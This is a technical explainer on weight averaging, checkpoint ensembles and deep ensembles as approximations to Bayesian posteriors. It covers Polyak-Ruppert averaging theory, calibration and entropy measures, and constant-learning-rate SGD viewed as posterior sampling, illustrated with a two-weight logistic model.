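# Weight averaging and checkpoint ensembles as substitutes for Bayesian ensembles

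## One set of weights, several sets, or a distribution over them

Weight averaging means taking the mean of several sets of neural network weights and using the result as one model. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside a network. Training changes them in many small steps, so one run produces many slightly different networks. Engineers usually keep only the last, but they can also average some of the earlier ones into a single network, or keep several and average their predictions. Both methods require little extra training, since the run produces those weights anyway, and they often predict better than the last weights alone.

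Weight averaging goes back to theorems from 1988 to 1992. It returned to deep learning around 2018 and is now used in training large language models. Researchers have also proposed using the checkpoints from a single training run as a lower-compute substitute for a Bayesian posterior (a probability distribution over the weights given the training data) or for the group of independently trained networks that commonly stands in for one. This is a bigger claim than saying that averaging improves predictions, because a network can predict well on average without indicating the inputs for which the training data doesn't settle the answer.

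### How training produces a trail of weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the difference. It multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the products to get the logit, z. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z into the probability that the answer is "yes". With weights (2, 3) and input (1, 0), the logit is 2 and the probability is 0.881.

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that grows as the predictions fit the training data worse. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to every weight, and each step moves the weights a little way downhill:

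new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through the whole training set, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average but has some error at any particular step, called gradient noise. The learning rate sets the size of the step and therefore how much of the noise gets into the weights. The weights keep fluctuating around a good region if the learning rate stays constant, and settle if it shrinks towards zero. The weights after a given step are called an iterate, and an iterate saved to disk is a checkpoint.

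Larger batches reduce noise in the gradient estimates by averaging over more gradients. Iterate averaging leaves those estimates unchanged and averages the iterates. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) lists it as a separate class of noise reduction.

Suppose that every training input was (1, 0) and that 88.1% of them were labeled "yes". In this model, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error times that weight's input. The first weight therefore moves to about 2, where the predicted and observed frequencies match. The second weight's input is always zero, so its gradient is always zero and it stays at its random starting value. If one run starts it at 3 and another at −3, the runs finish at (2, 3) and (2, −3), which average to (2, 0). All three models give 0.881 on (1, 0), so they fit the training data equally well.

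On the unusual input (1, 1), the first model gives 0.993 and the second 0.269, with a mean of 0.631. The averaged weights give 0.881, the same as on the familiar input.

### The posterior and its usual stand-in

A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution p(w) over the weights before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that each setting of the weights gives to the observed answers. For a training set D of inputs xₙ and answers yₙ, the posterior is

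p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × ∏ p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

Ordinary training looks for one high point of this distribution. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, spell out the correspondence: the loss is minus the log of the likelihood, and the usual penalty on large weights, called weight decay, plays the part of the prior. The Bayesian prediction instead uses every setting of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

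p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the Bayesian model average. Nobody can solve the integral for a large network, so practitioners draw several weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average their predictions. The crudest version uses a single trained network, which Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe as an approximation that puts all the posterior probability on one point. This does little harm when the posterior is narrow or when all the plausible weights give similar predictions. They argue that neither condition usually holds for modern networks, because many different solutions fit the data.

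The integral is easy to compute in the two-weight model. If the second weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, its posterior is the same distribution, because the data carry no information about that weight. Averaging the predictions over this posterior gives about 0.717 on the input (1, 1). The two trained models, taken as two samples, gave 0.631, which is too low but closer than 0.881. With more samples, the mean prediction would approach 0.717, whereas the prediction from the averaged weights would approach 0.881, because those weights would approach (2, 0).

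For real networks the common practical stand-in is the deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a short recipe:

- Start several copies of the same network from different random weights. Their default was five.
- Train each copy separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a loss that rewards honest probabilities.
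- At prediction time, run all of them and take the mean of their probabilities.

The recipe also included an optional step that trains on slightly perturbed inputs. It left out bagging, an older method that trains each member on its own random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in the experiments the lost data hurt more than the added variety helped. The members already varied enough because they started from different random weights and saw the data in different random orders.

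Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They argued that Bayesian model averaging assumes one setting of the weights is right and averages only until the data identify it, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is right. Wilson and Izmailov replied that a deep ensemble retrains one architecture on the same data, so with enough data it contracts onto one solution just as the posterior does. They added that approximating the Bayesian model average requires weight settings that make different predictions, because settings that predict alike are largely redundant, however far apart they are.

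That is a reasonable explanation of why deep ensembles work, but it does not show that random starts reach solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. The two-weight model shows one way this can fail. With weight decay, the second weight shrinks to zero in both runs, so both finish near (2, 0) and make the same predictions on every input, although the data still don't constrain that weight. The failure is less complete in larger networks, which have many separate solutions that weight decay does not entirely merge. Anchored ensembles fix the problem by pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero.

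Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for uncertainty in deep learning. But they note that deep ensembles lack the formal justification of older Bayesian methods, and that the ensembles' lead narrows when their individual members give well-calibrated probabilities.

Recent work on language models gives another reason to train several independent networks. When training text is scarce, an ensemble can predict better than a bigger single model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), ensembles of models that differed only in their random seed approached a lower limiting loss than a single model of increasing size. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), which held the corpus fixed, ensembles of four reached losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats below those of the corresponding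 wider or deeper single models. (A nat is the unit of loss and entropy when using natural logarithms.) Each member needs a full training run, which is why the checkpoints from a single run are an attractive alternative.

The two-weight model also gives a reason for caution about that trail. Late checkpoints of the same run share the same second weight, because nothing in the data moves it, so they would agree on (1, 1) no matter how many were saved. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) similarly found in *Deep Ensembles* that, for real image classifiers, checkpoints of one run predict much more alike than networks from different random starts.

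### What each kind of averaging costs

Write f(x, w) for the output of a network with weights w on input x. Given k sets of weights, the two operations are

weight averaging: f(x, (1/k) Σ wᵢ)

prediction averaging: (1/k) Σ f(x, wᵢ)

Weight averaging takes the mean before running the network, and prediction averaging takes it afterwards. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compare the two methods' formulas and the compute each needs at prediction time. Averaging the weights of k models takes only as much compute as running one model, while averaging their predictions takes k times as much. The paper's models were fine-tuned separately from one shared starting point, so both methods required the same training. The researchers fine-tuned an image model 72 times on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. A selective weight average reached 81.03% accuracy, compared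 with 81.19% for an ensemble of the models and 80.38% for the best single model. The weight average therefore achieved most of the ensemble's gain over the best single model while running only one network.

Averaging checkpoints from a single run adds even less overhead. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA), an equal average of checkpoints collected late in training under a constant or cyclical learning rate. SWA requires storing one running mean, which is updated at most once per pass through the data. They estimate the extra memory to be on the order of 10%, since intermediate results take up most of a network's memory during training, rather than weights. Networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales signals by statistics gathered during training, need one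 more pass over the data to gather those statistics for the averaged weights.

A distribution over weights is a third option, between a single average and several separate networks. SWAG, the method of Maddox and colleagues, fits a Gaussian to the checkpoints, from which the user can sample as many new networks as needed. It stores the mean of the weights, a running mean of their squares, and r recent deviations from the mean, each as large as the model.

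| Approach | Training runs | Model-sized objects to store | Network runs per input | Members that can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Weight average (SWA) | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Checkpoint ensemble of k | 1 | k | k | k |
| SWAG with S samples | 1 | r + 2 | S | S |
| Deep ensemble of M | M | M | M | M |

Some ensembles, including those in *Pre-training under infinite compute* and *Model soups*, average logits instead of probabilities. In the two-weight model, this gives the same result as averaging the weights, because a logit is a weighted sum. The mean logit on (1, 1) is (5 − 1)/2 = 2, so the predicted probability is 0.881. In a deep network, the logits are not linear in the weights, so the two averages differ. Even where they coincide, an ensemble that averages logits keeps all its members, so we can still see how far apart they are.

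### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy counts correct answers and ignores how much probability the model gave them. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The standard illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each:

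ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins, and it can be low even for an uninformative model. For example, a language model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequencies of words is perfectly calibrated (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*).

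A low negative log-likelihood (NLL) is harder to achieve in this way. NLL is the average negative log of the probability given to the correct answer, and lower is better. Only the true probabilities minimise its expected value, which makes it a proper scoring rule. Confident mistakes increase it sharply. The loss is 0.69 nats when the correct answer was given a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats when it was given 0.01.

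The three small models get the same scores on inputs like those in the training data. Each gives "yes" a probability of 0.881 on (1, 0), and the answer is "yes" 88.1% of the time, so each has an ECE of zero and an NLL of 0.365. Now suppose that inputs like (1, 1) start to arrive and the answer is "yes" half the time. The averaged weights then have a calibration gap of 0.381 and an NLL of 1.127. The two-member ensemble has a gap of 0.131 and an NLL of 0.729, close to the 0.693 that a perfect forecaster would get. If the answer to the new inputs were instead "yes" more than about 77% of the time, the averaged weights would have the better NLL because the ensemble's forecast would be too cautious.

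Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image networks of the time were badly overconfident, and Wilson and Izmailov attribute this to picking one set of weights and ignoring the others that fit the data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the question with newer families of models, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that modern networks are often better calibrated without correction than the older ones were. Wilson and Izmailov's explanation looks too strong for ordinary inputs, because Guo and colleagues removed much of the overconfidence while keeping a single set of weights. They used temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number chosen on held-out data.

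But temperature scaling cannot help with (1, 1). The averaged weights produce a logit of 2 on both the familiar input and the unusual one, so any rescaling gives both the same probability. More generally, Gillis and Trappenberg warn that good calibration on familiar data is a weak guide to behaviour once the data change.

### Splitting the entropy

Separating the two inputs takes a measure of how much the members differ. The starting point is entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 nats, when one answer is certain, to 0.693, when both are equally likely. The entropy of an ensemble's mean prediction splits exactly into two parts:

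entropy of the mean prediction = mean entropy of the members + disagreement

The disagreement term is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) arrived at it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* while working out which unlabelled example to have labelled. They wanted the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the weights. The entropy of a distribution over many weights is nearly impossible to measure, but the expected reduction in it equals the difference between two entropies over the possible answers, which are easy to compute. A high value means that the mean prediction is uncertain while the individual members are confident.

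On (1, 1), the ensemble's mean prediction of 0.631 has an entropy of 0.658 nats. The members' entropies average 0.311 nats, and the difference of 0.347 nats measures their disagreement. On (1, 0), the total entropy is 0.365 nats and the disagreement is zero. The averaged weights give an entropy of 0.365 nats on both inputs, and the disagreement is always zero because they define a single model.

People commonly read the first part as aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the world that no amount of data would remove, and the second as epistemic uncertainty, the model's lack of knowledge, which more data or capacity could reduce. This reading is somewhat questionable. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) identified incoherencies in both measures and questioned whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total.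 The second part can also be small when members favour opposite answers. If two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on a yes-or-no question, the second part is only 0.02 nats, because each member is close to undecided.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues raise the more basic objection that members of one family can all be missing the same thing. If the true answer depended on a third input that neither small model receives, both would be wrong together, and the resulting uncertainty would appear in the mean member entropy, which is usually interpreted as noise. Low disagreement is therefore poor evidence that a prediction is right. High disagreement is more informative, since at most one of two conflicting probabilities can be correct, but it can't be measured from a single averaged set of weights.

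The two-weight example is extreme because one weight is entirely free and the two runs end at opposite ends of its range. Checkpoints from a single run usually lie much closer together, and averaging their weights tends to give nearly the same result as averaging their predictions. How far the example applies to real networks depends on what averaging improves, when the weights visited during training spread out as a posterior would, and what is lost when several networks are combined into one.

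## Averaging the steps of a noisy search (1951 to 1992)

Averaging began as a remedy for badly chosen step sizes. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published stochastic approximation, a method for finding where an unknown function crosses zero from measurements that all contain random error. The method measures the function at the current point, takes a step in a direction based on the result, and repeats with smaller and smaller steps. SGD applies this method to the gradient of the loss, which is zero at the minimum, with the learning rate as the step size.

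The steps have to shrink for the search to settle, but if they shrink too fast, it can stall before it reaches the minimum. The usual conditions on the step sizes hₙ are

Σ hₙ = ∞ and Σ hₙ² < ∞

The infinite sum lets the search travel any distance, and the finite sum of squares limits the accumulated noise. Steps of 1/n satisfy both conditions, and in one simple problem they are ideal. To estimate the mean of a stream of numbers x₁, x₂, …, take the loss ½(w − x)², whose gradient is w − x. The update is

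wₙ = wₙ₋₁ − (1/n)(wₙ₋₁ − xₙ)

and wₙ is exactly the mean of the first n numbers. It works this well because the loss happens to have a curvature of 1.

### Why steps of c/n need the curvature

Let the loss be (a/2)(w − w*)², where w* is the best weight and a is the curvature. Suppose the gradient noise has variance C and the steps are c/n for some constant c. Each step multiplies the distance from w* by (1 − ca/n), and the noise adds c²C/n² to the variance. For large n, the variance of the last iterate approaches K/n, with

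K = c²C / (2ca − 1)

K is smallest at c = 1/a, where it equals C/a². So the best constant is the inverse of the curvature, but the curvature is usually unknown.

The formula holds only if c is greater than 1/(2a). Below that value, the starting error shrinks only as n^(−ca). With c = 1 and a = 0.01, a million steps remove about 13% of the starting error.

With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix A, the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along separate directions. The same constant c must work for all of them, and Blanchet, Glynn and Yang (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, note that it must exceed 1/(2 × the smallest eigenvalue). Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 0.01. The ideal constant for the flat direction is 100, but in the steep direction this makes the variance about 50 times the best possible.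 The first step also multiplies the error in the steep direction by −99 and the second by −49, and the error grows by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁸ before it starts to shrink. Starting the count at a larger n limits this growth, but choosing c still requires knowing the curvature.

The ideal choice replaces c with the matrix A⁻¹, which gives each direction its own constant, but this requires the Hessian at the unknown minimum. Statisticians tried several ways to adapt the steps during the search. In 1958, Kesten proposed setting the step size from the number of times that successive moves had changed direction. *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, by Broadie, Cicek and Zeevi, counts this scheme among the first of its kind. Lai and Robbins later designed procedures that estimated the slope as the search proceeded.

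### Longer steps and an average

David Ruppert, in a 1988 technical report at Cornell, and Boris Polyak, working independently, found a simpler solution. Let the steps shrink more slowly than 1/n, so that the search keeps moving, and return the mean of the iterates instead of the last one:

w̄ₙ = (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ₋₁) / n

This is Polyak-Ruppert averaging. Nemirovski and Yudin had already combined longer steps with averaging in 1978 for convex problems. What Ruppert, and then Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, added was the exact large-sample distribution of the error. With steps proportional to n^(−γ), for any γ between 1/2 and 1,

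√n (w̄ₙ − w*) → Normal(0, A⁻¹CA⁻¹)

where C is now the covariance matrix of the gradient noise at w*. After many steps, then, the average has a covariance of about A⁻¹CA⁻¹/n. The step size has dropped out of the formula. The ideal steps of A⁻¹/n would produce the same covariance, and asymptotically no method can do better. Averaging gets there without ever computing A.

The squared error of the last iterate falls only as n^(−γ). With γ = 2/3, a million steps reduce it by a factor on the order of 10⁴, but reduce the squared error of the average by a factor on the order of 10⁶.

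The proof is short for a quadratic loss and a constant step h. Write δₖ for wₖ − w* and ξₖ for the gradient noise. One step of SGD is

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ − h(Aδₖ + ξₖ₊₁)

Solve this for Aδₖ:

Aδₖ = (δₖ − δₖ₊₁)/h − ξₖ₊₁

Now average over the n steps. The differences δₖ − δₖ₊₁ cancel in a chain, leaving only the two ends:

w̄ₙ − w* = A⁻¹(δ₀ − δₙ)/(hn) − A⁻¹ × (mean of the noise)

The term with the two ends shrinks as 1/n. The mean of the noise shrinks only as 1/√n, so it dominates in the long run, and by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal with covariance C/n. Multiplying this covariance by A⁻¹ on both sides gives the covariance of the average, A⁻¹CA⁻¹/n. The average behaves as if all n noise terms had been averaged first and then used in a single perfect Newton step.

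The limits on γ come from extending this argument. When the steps shrink, the differences no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is negligible only if γ is below 1. When the loss is not quadratic, the gradient differs from Aδₖ by an error of order |δₖ|², which is typically of order k^(−γ). Summed over the run and divided by √n, this error is of order n^(1/2−γ), so it vanishes only if γ is above 1/2. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, proves the general theorem under these conditions:

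- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive number in every direction. It is also smooth, with a bounded third derivative.
- The noise averages to zero at each step, whatever the current weights. It need not be independent from step to step.
- The noise has slightly more than a finite variance (a bounded moment of some order above two), and its average covariance settles at C.
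- The steps shrink as n^(−γ), with γ strictly between 1/2 and 1.

Kushner and Yang (1993), in *Stochastic approximation with averaging of the iterates*, gave a simpler proof and showed that the effect is a general property of stochastic approximation. But a neural network violates the convexity condition. Even the two-weight model from the introduction does, because the curvature along its unconstrained second weight is zero, so A has no inverse.

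### A steep direction and a flat one

Small but nonzero curvatures are the more common problem. Huang (2021) points out in *Acceleration of Stochastic Approximation by Averaging*, a set of lecture slides on the 1992 paper, that the steps needn't shrink at all for a quadratic loss. A constant step works as long as the step times the curvature stays between 0 and 2. Using a constant step makes the variances easy to calculate exactly.

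Take a step of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1. With curvature a, each step keeps a fraction ρ = 1 − 0.1a of the current distance from w* and adds fresh noise. Once the search has settled, a single iterate has variance

0.1 / (a(2 − 0.1a))

and the mean of n successive iterates has that variance multiplied by

(1/n) × [(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) − 2ρ(1 − ρⁿ)/(n(1 − ρ)²)]

| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
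| Steps needed to forget a position | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| Variance of one iterate | 0.053 | 5.00 |
| Variance of a 1,000-step average | 0.00099 | 3.68 |
| A⁻¹CA⁻¹/n for 1,000 steps | 0.001 | 10 |
| Variance of a 100,000-step average | 0.00001 | 0.099 |

At curvature 1, the theorem is accurate after 1,000 steps. The correlation between iterates fades within some tens of steps, so the run is equivalent to about 53 independent draws. At curvature 0.01, the correlation takes about 1,000 steps to fade. The run is then equivalent to 1.4 independent draws, and averaging lowers the variance only from 5.00 to about 3.7. The theorem gives 10, which is higher than the variance of a single iterate, a sign that 1,000 steps is far too few for its long-run result to apply in that direction. With 100,000 steps, the theorem gives 0.1, and the exact variance is close to that.

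In each direction, the expected excess loss is half the curvature times the variance. The steep and flat directions contribute 0.026 and 0.025 for single iterates, and 0.0005 and 0.018 for the 1,000-step average. Averaging removes nearly all of the noise in the steep direction, so about 97% of the remaining excess loss comes from the flat one. This is a reason to expect averaging to help most in directions that the data already determine well.

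These figures assume that the search has already settled. If it starts far from the minimum, the average also includes the iterates from the approach. In the flat direction, 37% of the starting distance remains in the last iterate after 1,000 steps and 63% remains in the average, so averaging makes this part of the error worse. Even in the steep direction, 1% remains in the average and almost none in the last iterate.

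In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Machine Learning*, Bach and Moulines (2011) proved bounds for finite runs that include this effect. The leading term is the one from the 1992 theorem and does not depend on the step size. The starting point's influence on the average fades only as 1/n, much more slowly than its influence on the last iterate when γ is below 1. They mention the common fix of averaging only after a certain number of steps, which Lakshmanan (2026) calls tail averaging in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*. In the steep direction, dropping the first 100 steps removes almost all trace of the start and raises the variance only from about 0.0010 to 0.0011, but in the flat direction 100 steps are far too few.

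Bach and Moulines also tested how much a wrong step size matters. They ran SGD on the loss ½w² with steps of c × n^(−γ), setting c to 1/5, 1 or 5 and repeating each run 100 times. With γ = 1/2, the error of the last iterate ended up proportional to c, while the error of the average ended up the same for all three constants. With γ = 1 and a small c, convergence was very slow even with averaging. With the largest constant, the error grew by as much as 10⁵ early on before the run recovered, and averaging did not prevent this.

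In another test they used losses with the shapes w² and w⁴. The theorem doesn't apply to w⁴, because it has no curvature at its minimum. Steps of 1/n were the fastest on w⁴ without averaging, but with averaging they were the slowest, and steps that shrank as 1/√n did better. These results are consistent with their theory for convex losses without strong convexity, where averaging still helps but the guaranteed rate for the loss is closer to 1/√n than to 1/n.

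For linear regression with a squared loss, the step size can stay constant. *Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2018) describes a later result by Bach and Moulines that the average then has an expected squared prediction error of at most a constant times d/t, for d weights and t steps. Choosing the step size requires only a bound on the size of the data. The guarantee does not extend to losses that are not quadratic, because with a constant step the |δₖ|² error in the proof does not shrink to zero and the average can settle slightly away from w*.

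### When the covariance matches a posterior

The covariance A⁻¹CA⁻¹/n measures how much the average would vary if someone repeated the whole search with fresh data, whereas a posterior describes which weights are plausible given one dataset. Under certain conditions, the posterior's covariance equals this one numerically.

If the loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to each example, and the model is correctly specified (some setting w* gives the true probabilities), then C = A. This follows because the model's probabilities sum to 1 for every w. Differentiating that sum once shows that the gradient averages to zero when the data come from the model itself. Differentiating again shows that the covariance of the gradient equals the average Hessian. Statisticians call this matrix the Fisher information.

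After one pass over N independent examples, the average therefore has covariance

A⁻¹AA⁻¹/N = A⁻¹/N

As Chewi explains, this is also the large-sample covariance of the maximum likelihood estimate, and it equals the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest covariance that any unbiased estimator can have. The log of the posterior is the log of the prior minus the loss summed over N examples, and the curvature of that sum is about N × A near the best weights. With enough data, the prior hardly matters, and the posterior is close to a normal distribution with the same covariance, A⁻¹/N.

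The first weight of the two-weight model shows the match. On the input (1, 0), the gradient for that weight is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The gradient's variance and the curvature are both p(1 − p), which is 0.105 at p = 0.881. One pass over 1,000 examples should give an averaged weight with a standard deviation of about 0.098, and under a weak prior the posterior has nearly the same standard deviation. A strict proof needs a small penalty or a limit on the weights, because the logistic loss flattens out far from its minimum. The match fails for the second weight, because its posterior is as wide as its prior but averaging only returns its starting value.

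When the model is misspecified, the variance of the averaged weight no longer matches the posterior variance, even where the curvature is well above zero. Suppose a model for estimating a mean assumes that the observations have variance 1, but their true variance is 4. The loss is ½(w − x)², so A = 1, while the gradient noise has variance C = 4. The averaged weight has variance 4/N, but the model's posterior has variance 1/N. Both distributions are centred in the right place, but the posterior is only half as wide as it should be, so its 95% interval covers the true mean about 67% of the time. A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N describes the error correctly, while the posterior understates it because it is calculated from the assumed noise variance.

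If SGD draws its examples repeatedly from a fixed training set, the average converges to the minimum of the training loss. More steps remove more of the gradient noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only N examples. If n counts steps, then after ten passes A⁻¹CA⁻¹/n is ten times too small as a measure of that uncertainty. The same problem applies to networks trained for many passes over their data.

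In all of these cases, Polyak-Ruppert averaging returns a single set of weights. The covariance in the theorem is a property of the procedure and can't be recovered from those weights alone. The individual iterates also have a spread, and researchers later studied when it could stand in for a posterior, but it differs from the spread in the theorem. In the steep direction above, a single iterate has 53 times the variance of the 1,000-step average.

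### Error bars from a single run

To put an interval around the average, one needs an estimate of V = A⁻¹CA⁻¹. For any weighted sum of the weights, with coefficients v, the 95% interval is

v·w̄ₙ ± 1.96 × √(vᵀVv / n)

Statisticians can estimate V in several ways from the run that produced the average. A plug-in estimator measures A and C separately and combines them, which requires second derivatives. Batch means needs only the iterates. It cuts the run into blocks, averages the iterates within each block, and measures how much the block averages differ. If the blocks are long enough that the search's position at the end of one barely depends on its position at the start, the block averages have covariance of about V/b, where b is the block length. Multiplying their observed covariance by b then gives an estimate of V. Online versions update the estimate at each step without storing the whole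 run. Other methods rely on the bootstrap or on several parallel runs. Estimating the full matrix V is impractical for a large network, because with a million weights it has a trillion entries.

Batch means, like averaging, works poorly when curvature is low. With the 1,000-step runs above cut into ten blocks of 100, the method's average estimate of V is about 0.90 at curvature 1, where the true value is 1, but about 129 at curvature 0.01, where the true value is 10,000. The estimate is too low because the search has barely moved, which makes the ten block averages similar. It gives a standard error of about 0.36 for the overall average, whose true standard deviation is 1.92.

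Longer runs fix this, but slowly. Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out how slowly for steps proportional to n^(−γ). They constructed a smooth loss with a single weight and a curvature between 1/2 and 3/2, about as easy a problem as SGD ever faces. Even there, the gap between the true distribution of the average and the normal distribution in the theorem is of order

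n^(1/2−γ) + n^(γ−1)

The n^(1/2−γ) term is the bias that arises because the loss is not quadratic. The n^(γ−1) term arises because the variance of the average takes time to reach its limit. Larger γ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and the best compromise is γ = 3/4, where the gap falls as n^(−1/4). Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps, even if V is known exactly. The interval narrows faster, as n^(−1/2), so a long run can give a narrow interval whose actual coverage still differs noticeably from the stated 95%.

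If V must also be estimated from the run, the required number of steps rises to at least the order of ε⁻⁶. Making both the normal approximation and the variance estimate ten times more accurate could then take a million times as many steps, compared with 10,000 times when V is known. This is because an iterate provides information about the curvature A only when it is away from the minimum, where the slope is not zero, so each step adds less information as the search approaches the minimum. The total information grows only as n^(1−γ), which is the cube root of the number of steps when γ = 2/3.

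Belomestny and colleagues qualify this result. The bound applies to estimators that use only the iterates and the step sizes, and measurements of the second derivatives could provide information that the iterates lack. It also requires the normal approximation and the variance estimate to be accurate separately, so it doesn't rule out a method whose intervals have good coverage for another reason. But it does suggest that the iterates are an inefficient source of information about uncertainty, even for a problem with one weight and one minimum.

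These results assume that the gradient noise has finite variance. In *Convergence Rates of Stochastic Gradient Descent under Infinite Noise Variance*, Wang, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2021) studied noise with tails so heavy that the variance is infinite, and cited measurements that suggest such tails in several kinds of neural network. They proved that unmodified SGD can still converge to the minimum if the Hessian meets a stricter condition than usual. The average also converges, but its error follows a stable distribution instead of a normal one, so confidence intervals based on the 1992 theorem are wrong. Stable distributions are the limits of sums of heavy-tailed variables, and they produce occasional very large errors.

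Convergence is also slower when the variance is infinite. If the probability of a gradient larger than r falls as r^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, the error of the average over n steps shrinks roughly as n^(−(1−1/α)). At α = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3), so a run 1,000 times as long reduces the error 10-fold, compared with about 32-fold under finite variance. A network trained on a fixed dataset has only finitely many possible gradients at any given weights, so infinite variance is an idealisation, but it can still be the better description if a few of those gradients are enormous.

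Averaging remains worthwhile under heavy tails. Blanchet and colleagues proved that the average is at least as concentrated, in every direction, as the last iterate of a search with well-chosen steps of c/n. They also built confidence regions that don't require knowing how heavy the tails are. Their method divides the average's error by a measure of spread computed from the same iterates, which cancels the unknown scale. The distribution of this ratio still depends on the tails and the Hessian, so the method estimates its quantiles from short additional runs of SGD.

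## Reading constant-rate training as sampling from a posterior (2016 to 2017)

Averaging removes most of the scatter in the iterates, but the scatter may be useful. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around the minimum of the training loss, and after enough steps the distribution of their positions stops changing. With plenty of data, the posterior is also a bell-shaped distribution around the same minimum. If the two distributions matched, iterates saved from an ordinary training run would be posterior samples.

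In *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016), Mandt, Hoffman and Blei worked out which settings bring constant-rate training closest to sampling from a posterior. Their longer paper, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), added a way to draw samples by averaging iterates.

### The spread of the iterates

Take the loss to be the average over N training examples of minus the log probability of the answer, plus 1/N of minus the log of the prior. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−N × loss). Each step of SGD uses a random batch of S examples and a learning rate ε. The theory makes four assumptions:

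- The gradient noise is Gaussian with covariance C/S, where C is the covariance of the gradient from one example. The central limit theorem makes this plausible for large batches.
- C is the same everywhere the iterates go.
- The steps are small enough to treat training as a continuous process.
- The loss is quadratic in the region the iterates visit, and its Hessian A has positive curvature in every direction.

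Under these assumptions the weights follow an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random motion with a pull towards the centre that grows in proportion to the distance. Its stationary distribution is Gaussian, and the covariance Σ solves

ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) C

The papers write C as BBᵀ. The equation follows from a single step, which multiplies the distance from the minimum by (I − εA) and adds noise with covariance (ε²/S)C. Once the distribution has stopped changing, the covariance is the same before and after the step:

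Σ = (I − εA) Σ (I − εA) + (ε²/S) C

Expanding this and dividing by ε gives the equation above with an extra term, εAΣA, on the right. The continuous-time assumption drops that term. For one weight with curvature a and noise variance c, the result is

variance of an iterate = εc / (2aS)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a, c and S all equal to 1, this gives 0.050. The exact value is 0.053.

### Matching the posterior

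For a quadratic loss the posterior covariance is A⁻¹/N, so a single weight has posterior variance 1/(aN). The curvature appears in the same place in both variances and cancels. They are equal when

ε = 2S / (Nc)

With 50,000 examples, batches of 128 and a noise variance of 1, the matching learning rate is 0.00512. Training at 0.05 gives the iterates almost ten times the posterior variance, or about three times the standard deviation. Momentum, which carries part of each move over into the next, increases the variance further. In this theory, a momentum of 0.9 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in the learning rate, so the iterates would have about 98 times the posterior variance.

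The width of the supposed posterior therefore depends on the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes the variance of the iterates ten times smaller, even though the data, the model and the prior are the same. Ten times as many examples would make the true posterior variance ten times smaller, but N does not appear in the formula for the iterates. Their variance would stay the same unless someone adjusted the learning rate to match.

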